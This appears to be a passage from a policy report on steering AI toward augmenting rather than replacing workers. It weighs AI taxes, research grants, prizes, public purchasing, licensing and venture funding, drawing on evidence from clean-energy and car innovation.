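Gordon and Patel compare three kinds of AI tax. A tax on the computing used to train models discourages the training that improves them, and raises less as training becomes more efficient. A token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. A tax on windfall profits would not discourage the use of AI, but such profits are hard to identify and the money might take years to arrive. They instead recommend taxing capital income more effectively, for example by raising capital gains rates or ending the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited.

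Their main concern is the national debt. They cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI lowers projected federal debt in 2056 by 39 to 49 percentage points of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. Debt would still reach at least 126 percent of GDP, up from 101 percent now. The reduction is largest in the scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the wealthy. If that is right, a government that cares only about its budget has no reason to discourage automation, as long as it taxes the resulting profits.

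Economists who want to raise revenue efficiently may also prefer not to tax automation. In a Brookings article, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) say that governments should distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use in production. By Diamond and Mirrlees's reasoning, a tax on an AI companion or an AI-generated film would do less economic damage than a tax on accounting software. But the accounting software is more likely to replace an employee, so a tax designed to raise revenue efficiently would do almost nothing to protect employees from being replaced. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest that governments might eventually tax the resources that AGI systems accumulate. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which did not review the article.

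### Investment and competition abroad

Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax on computing would slow productivity growth, drive investment abroad and do little for workers. The Tax Foundation makes a similar argument against Wyden's and Warner's plans. It adds that the plans would complicate the tax code and draw arbitrary lines between companies that can deduct their full costs and those that cannot.

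How much investment would leave the country depends on whether the tax is based on the location of the data center or of the customer. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, uses Korinek and Lockwood's distinction between taxing the stock of chips and data centers and taxing their use. An AI developer can avoid an American tax on chips by training its models in another country. A tax on sales to American customers is harder to avoid, but those customers may lose business to foreign competitors that use untaxed AI, as an American accounting firm might to a rival in India.

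At the proposed rates, a tax on customers' use of AI would do little harm to competitiveness. Even a 20 percent token tax would add only $600 to work that used to cost $60,000, so few customers would move work abroad to avoid it. Such a small increase would also do little to change the direction of AI. The risk to competitiveness is greater for developers, because computing is one of their largest costs.

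Many critics want a neutral tax code, one that does not favor any kind of business or investment over another. Leddy calls this a common theme among experts from across the political spectrum. Neutrality is a good argument against singling out data centers, but it is also an argument against the present system, because a company that replaces a worker avoids payroll taxes. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates, who supports taxes on tokens and robots, has argued that the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." Lower payroll taxes would reduce that bias without requiring anyone to define automation.

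AI companies' profits go to only a few countries. A country with no large AI developers cannot collect much from those profits or from data centers, so it has more reason than the United States to tax the use of AI. That tax would fall on the copilots its companies use as well as on the agents that replace its workers. At an International Monetary Fund (IMF) meeting in October 2026, participants debated taxes on chips, computing and AI services, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). Such taxes might soften the effect on jobs but would delay the gains in productivity and wages.

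## Using public money, purchasing and rules to change the direction

Governments also influence invention through what they buy, the research they fund and the rules they set. The best evidence that they can redirect it comes from clean energy.

### Redirecting invention in energy and cars

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models researchers who choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology. Each improvement builds on earlier ones. If customers can easily switch between the two, the more advanced technology has the larger market, so researchers keep improving it. Because dirty technology starts out more advanced, it stays ahead unless a policy intervenes.

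Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, give a formula for the profit from clean research relative to dirty research. With convenient values for some of its terms, it is

(1 + q) × (1 + τ)^3 × a

where q is a subsidy for clean research, τ (tau) is a tax on dirty energy, and a is the productivity of clean technology relative to dirty. Suppose a is 0.5. Without a policy, clean research earns half as much and nobody does it. A subsidy of just over 100 percent, or a tax of just over 26 percent, would move every researcher to clean technology. If they improve it by 2 percent a year, it catches up after 35 years. The policy can then end, because clean research has become the more profitable kind. If the government waits ten years while dirty technology improves, the subsidy has to start at about 144 percent and the catch-up takes 45 years.

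Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues recommend combining a pollution tax with a research subsidy. The tax reduces pollution now, while the subsidy rewards researchers for making later inventions easier, a benefit they would otherwise ignore. A tax high enough to do both jobs would cost the economy more than necessary.

This argument applies only partly to automation. In the climate model, once dirty technology is ahead, its lead grows. In the task model, automation lowers wages, which makes further automation less profitable. A temporary push toward tools for workers would have lasting effects only if developers also build on their own or each other's earlier work.

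Car companies redirect their innovation in response to fuel prices. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied the patents of 3,412 companies and individuals. They classified patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. They measured the fuel prices each patent holder faced using weights based on patents from before 1986, a method that co-author Hémous later applied to wages.

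When fuel prices rose by 10 percent, patent holders filed about 10 percent more clean patents and 5 percent fewer dirty ones the next year. Companies that already had many clean patents, or had inventors in countries where other companies invented clean technology, also filed more clean patents later, and the same was true of dirty patents. Machinery makers filed more automation patents when there was more automation knowledge around them, but not when they already had many automation patents of their own.

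In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, clean technology caught up with dirty technology only well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, but by 2020 if prices rose permanently by 40 percent. The increase directly leads to about 39 percent more clean patents and 17 percent fewer dirty ones. That alone would not close the gap, because dirty patents outnumbered clean ones by almost three to one. The rest of the shift comes from companies building on the additional clean inventions. They treat the results as a rough exploration, not a forecast.

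Dechezleprêtre and Hémous review studies of other policies, two of which appear in the table with the result for cars.

| Policy | Comparison | Change in patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel prices 10% higher | Car inventors with markets in different countries | Clean +10%, dirty −5% |
| European carbon market, from 2005 | Similar companies with and without plants large enough to fall under it | Low-carbon +30% |
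| Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-depleting chemicals (CFCs) | CFC substitutes and similar molecules | Substitutes +400% |

In all three cases, officials could identify what they wanted to reduce. They could tax fuel at the pump, and chemists could tell a CFC from its substitute, but no measurement of an AI accounting model shows whether it will replace a bookkeeper. The effect of more efficient combustion engines on pollution is similarly ambiguous, because they burn less fuel per mile but also make gasoline cars more attractive.

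### Research grants and venture capital

Research grants can affect investors directly. The Small Business Innovation Research program requires American agencies to reserve part of their research budgets for small companies. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) studied the program at the Department of Energy. Officials announce narrow competitions, such as one for solar-powered water desalination, and rank the applicants. A separate office then decides how many awards to make, usually one or two for about ten applicants. The officials don't know the cutoff when they rank, so companies just above and just below it should be much alike, and comparing them works like a small experiment.

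Howell (2019) studied U.S. Department of Energy grants for energy efficiency, renewable energy and fossil energy. A first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, so the department spends about $1.7 million on these grants for each additional company that attracts venture investors. Winners also employed about 19 percent more people and paid 11 percent higher wages than they otherwise would have. The second-stage grants of up to $1 million had no measurable effect on employment or wages, and little or none on venture funding.

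Howell concludes that the grant money mattered because it paid for prototypes, which let companies show investors that their technology worked. She found that the officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed, which suggests that investors were not treating a grant as a seal of approval. She also considers that explanation unlikely in the published version of the study, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017).

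Grants helped most when venture capital was scarce. They did more for young companies, and more for companies in new markets such as solar and wind than for those in coal and natural gas. Venture capital for AI is plentiful, so a grant to a typical AI start-up would probably achieve less. A grant may do more for a start-up that makes tools for a neglected occupation, as it did for solar companies, but only if investors doubt that the tool works. A prototype built with the grant won't persuade investors who think the market is too small.

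### Grants and prizes for AI

In their 2026 paper on AI and work, Acemoglu and colleagues propose grants for research on how AI can support people's decisions and help them learn. The grants would lower the cost of developing tools for workers but would not raise what customers pay for them.

Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest prizes, like those of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). A prize raises the developer's revenue if the project succeeds and costs the government little if it fails. China encourages similar competition among the companies it subsidizes, most of which fail. They doubt that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States.

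The US Air Force has used both specific and open-ended requests in its small-business program, and Howell summarizes the results in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Conventional competitions asked for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, companies could also enter open competitions and propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital and the military more likely to adopt its technology, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either.

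An open competition for workplace AI might attract mostly automation, so a prize would need to specify a result without specifying the technology. One option is to test each system with both trained and untrained people. If certified aircraft mechanics find 95 of 100 faults with a tool and untrained people find 93, the mechanics' training makes little difference. If the untrained people find only 60, expertise still matters. A prize for the tool that most improves certified mechanics' results, while leaving a wide gap between them and untrained people, would favor the AMT Assistant over the Aviation Maintenance Automator. Some governments may also want tools that open a profession to newcomers, and this test would reject those.

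### Buying for hospitals and schools

Governments have the most influence where they are the main customer. In 2023, public insurance programs paid for $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion in US health care spending, according to figures cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, and public money covered 92 percent of spending on schools. When governments buy tools for nurses and teachers, they give developers a larger market for those tools.

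Payment rules can matter as much as purchases. Suppose Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, pays a clinic $100 for a checkup, and a nurse practitioner's time costs the clinic $60. If Medicare paid the same for a software checkup that costs the clinic $10, the clinic would gain $50 by replacing the nurse practitioner. If Medicare paid only when a clinician was responsible for the checkup, the clinic could not profit from replacing her. If it also added $15 for using an approved diagnostic tool that costs $10, the clinic would gain $5 by buying the tool. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest using Medicare and Medicaid payments to support care by nurse practitioners with AI tools. They also want a federal team of AI experts to advise agencies, which currently lack the knowledge to write such rules.

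Public money can spread a technology quickly, as it did with electronic health records. The HITECH Act of 2009 paid hospitals and doctors to adopt them and later penalized those that did not. The share of hospitals with these records rose from 9.4 percent in 2008 to 83.8 percent in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. Hospitals received $21.8 billion and office-based providers $16.2 billion, according to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services*.

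In a study of the Meaningful Use electronic health record incentive program, Lite, Gordon and Stern (2020) found that venture investment in health information technology grew much faster after the act than venture investment as a whole. These deals were also 13.6 percent more likely than other health care deals to be seed investments, the earliest kind. Investors might have become more interested in health technology anyway, but a rise in very early deals fits with investors anticipating a new market.

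The program was much less successful at influencing how hospitals used the records. It rewarded them for steps such as collecting data and adopting secure email, and critics called it a "check the box" exercise. It did little to spread more advanced functions. Officials certified products before hospitals installed them, but the checks after installation were "never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. A similar program for AI could pay a hospital to install an approved assistant for nurses without officials noticing that the hospital used it to employ fewer nurses.

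### Competition, workers' rights and licensing

Acemoglu and colleagues want stricter antitrust enforcement because start-ups tend to build what will get them acquired by large AI companies. If regulators blocked more acquisitions, start-ups would have more reason to design products for other buyers. But venture funds depend on acquisitions, so blocking more of them would lower the expected return on all start-ups, including those that make tools for workers.

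More competition does not necessarily favor those tools either. A study of the car industry reviewed by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous found that companies invented more clean technology when consumers cared more about the environment, especially where competition was intense. By the same logic, competition among AI developers should give employers more of what they want, which would mean faster automation if they mainly want smaller payrolls.

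Giving workers more influence changes what employers can gain from AI. Acemoglu and colleagues propose health and safety rules that limit intrusive monitoring and the use of untested AI. Such rules would make surveillance software less valuable to employers and so less attractive to develop. Unions could also negotiate over how employers use AI. A union that can only raise wages increases what employers save by replacing its members, so it would also need a say over the technology.

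Companies now train AI on recordings of their best employees' work, though few employees would willingly train a replacement. Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers more control over such material. Payment alone would probably not change what developers build. Suppose the makers of the Automator and the AMT Assistant each had to pay 100 experienced mechanics $50,000 for their case notes. The $5 million would be less than 0.1 percent of the Automator's yearly market, calculated earlier as $6.4 billion, but 1.6 percent of the Assistant's $322 million. The payment would therefore burden the Assistant more than the Automator, as a token tax would. A right to refuse the use of their work would give mechanics more control, but developers could still train on the work of those who accepted.

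Looser licensing would raise the return on tools that let people do more advanced work. A diagnostic assistant for nurse practitioners is worth little where the law reserves diagnosis for doctors, and the American Medical Association has resisted changing such laws for decades. Research generally finds that licensing reduces competition and raises prices, with mixed effects on quality. But licensing also ensures that a person does the work. As long as the law requires certified mechanics, airlines cannot use the Automator to replace them with untrained staff. Governments that want to encourage augmentation could let more kinds of workers do a task while still requiring one of them to be responsible for it.

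### Changing what investors fund

Governments also subsidize investors directly. Most American states and more than 14 countries offer tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. Howell and her co-authors found that the American credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18 percent but did not appear to create more high-tech companies or jobs. Some of the money went to investments that insiders or founders' relatives would have made anyway. Professional investors paid little attention to the credits, and one wrote in a survey, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss."

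For a venture capital fund, a tax credit for funding tools for workers would rarely outweigh a larger market for automation. A 20 percent credit on a $5 million investment is worth $1 million. If the fund's stake could one day be worth $600 million, a larger market that raised the chance of that from 2 to 3 percent would add $6 million to the stake's expected value.

Public or philanthropic funds can accept smaller markets and lower returns. In July 2025 a group of funders including the Gates Foundation announced they would spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers, social workers and others who help people in difficulty, through a new organization called NextLadder Ventures. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year program that includes work and the economy among its priorities. Acemoglu and colleagues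 are working with several small companies and nonprofits to develop a tool that suggests lesson plans and student groups to teachers, and they plan to test it in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

These efforts are tiny compared with venture capital investment. NextLadder's budget averages about $67 million a year, roughly what venture capitalists invested every hour in the third quarter of 2026.

Public money could do more if it changed the size of venture funds. The AMT Assistant would return only about half of a $200 million fund, but it could repay a $50 million fund in full, even if that fund owned only 10 percent of the company. A government or foundation that put $500 million into ten small funds instead of one large one would make more products for narrow markets worth funding. No official would have to classify those products as automation or augmentation, though some would still be automation.

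Public equity stakes have so far done little to influence products. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, but without a board seat, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The stake gives taxpayers a share of any profit but doesn't change what Intel makes. To influence products, the government would have to use its votes, as it would under Senator Sanders's bill.

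Disclosure would help only investors who care whether AI products replace workers or assist them. In 2025 New York State began asking employers on layoff notices whether automation had contributed, which shows what happened to workers but not what AI companies sell. Investors would learn more if AI developers reported how much of their revenue came from customers who pay per employee and how much from those who pay for finished work. A pension fund could then avoid companies whose products replace its members. But most investors seem to care about returns from either kind of product, and they might use the same figures to find the companies that replace the most workers.

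### Can officials tell the difference?

Gans's objection, that nobody can reliably predict what a tool will do to jobs, applies to every policy that rewards augmentation. Howell's research partly supports it, since officials' rankings of applicants did not predict success even within narrow technical fields. The energy grants still worked because officials only had to choose the field. Officials who wanted more solar power could simply fund solar companies. But funding medical AI would not be enough to help nurses, because the field includes both tools that assist them and tools that replace them.

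Even a government that owns an AI tool and employs its users can find it hard to tell whether the tool automates or augments their work. In 2021 the United States Patent and Trademark Office began adding AI to the software its examiners use to search for earlier inventions, and by June 2024 almost 80 percent of examiners had used the new features. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker because examiners can spend more time on judgment. If it only speeds up existing work, it may just save labor. The outcome depends on whether the office asks for more thorough examinations or hires fewer examiners, which the developer cannot decide.

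Officials can avoid some of this difficulty by judging results afterward. In 2024, a Chinese food delivery platform added a chatbot that makes phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments. Researchers cited by Acemoglu and colleagues found that the chatbot closed the gap in customer reviews between these couriers and others. A government could hold back part of a subsidy until it had similar evidence about staffing, pay and the quality of work. Experience with health records suggests that the government would need to plan and pay for those checks from the start.

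A mistaken subsidy also does less harm than a mistaken ban or tax. If officials subsidize an assistant that employers later use to replace people, the government has wasted the subsidy and hurt some workers, but customers still get a product they value. If officials mistake an assistant for automation and tax it heavily, it may never reach the market.

### Small sums and foreign competitors

The federal government's AI research budget is about 0.4 percent of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will probably spend on capital projects in 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues think it is still enough to make a difference, but that seems too optimistic for general-purpose models. About 70 percent of new American AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004, and no plausible grant program would outbid the companies that hire them.

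Public money is more likely to make a difference with neglected products. At the rate Howell found, $150 million would pay for 1,000 first grants, and about 90 more companies would go on to raise venture capital. That estimate may be too high for software, where prototypes are cheap. Public purchasing involves far more money. Government insurance programs spent $2.1 trillion on health care in 2023, nearly three times those four companies' capital spending. Redirecting even 1 percent of it would create a market of $21 billion a year.

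Cuts in public funding can also change the direction of research. Howell and her co-authors found that when federal funding fell, university researchers became about half as likely to found a high-tech start-up and twice as likely to appear as inventors on a patent. This was partly because they turned to private funders, who more often kept the results for themselves.

Money may also not be the main obstacle. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said at a February 2026 event that government could not do the job alone and that researchers in the industry would need to change their priorities.

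Foreign companies could continue to automate regardless of what one government does. In the working-paper edition of their climate study, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues found that environmental regulation in rich countries alone may prevent a global disaster if clean technology is a good enough substitute for dirty technology. But that result concerns pollution, where clean technology can replace dirty technology abroad once it is cheap enough. A better tool for bookkeepers doesn't stop a foreign company from selling bookkeeping done without bookkeepers.

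Research on wind power is a more practical guide. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report that domestic policies affect wind inventions 12 times as much as equivalent foreign ones, but that foreign markets have more effect in total because they are much larger. One country can therefore start developing a technology, though its inventors will eventually design for customers elsewhere. Tools for workers could spread abroad, as German robots have.

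Grants and government purchases do less than taxes to drive companies abroad, because they don't raise the cost of doing business at home. They offer the most protection in hospitals and schools, where most of the work must be done near the patient or pupil and the government pays for much of it. Bookkeeping and customer support get the least protection, because companies can buy them from foreign suppliers that use whatever AI is cheapest.
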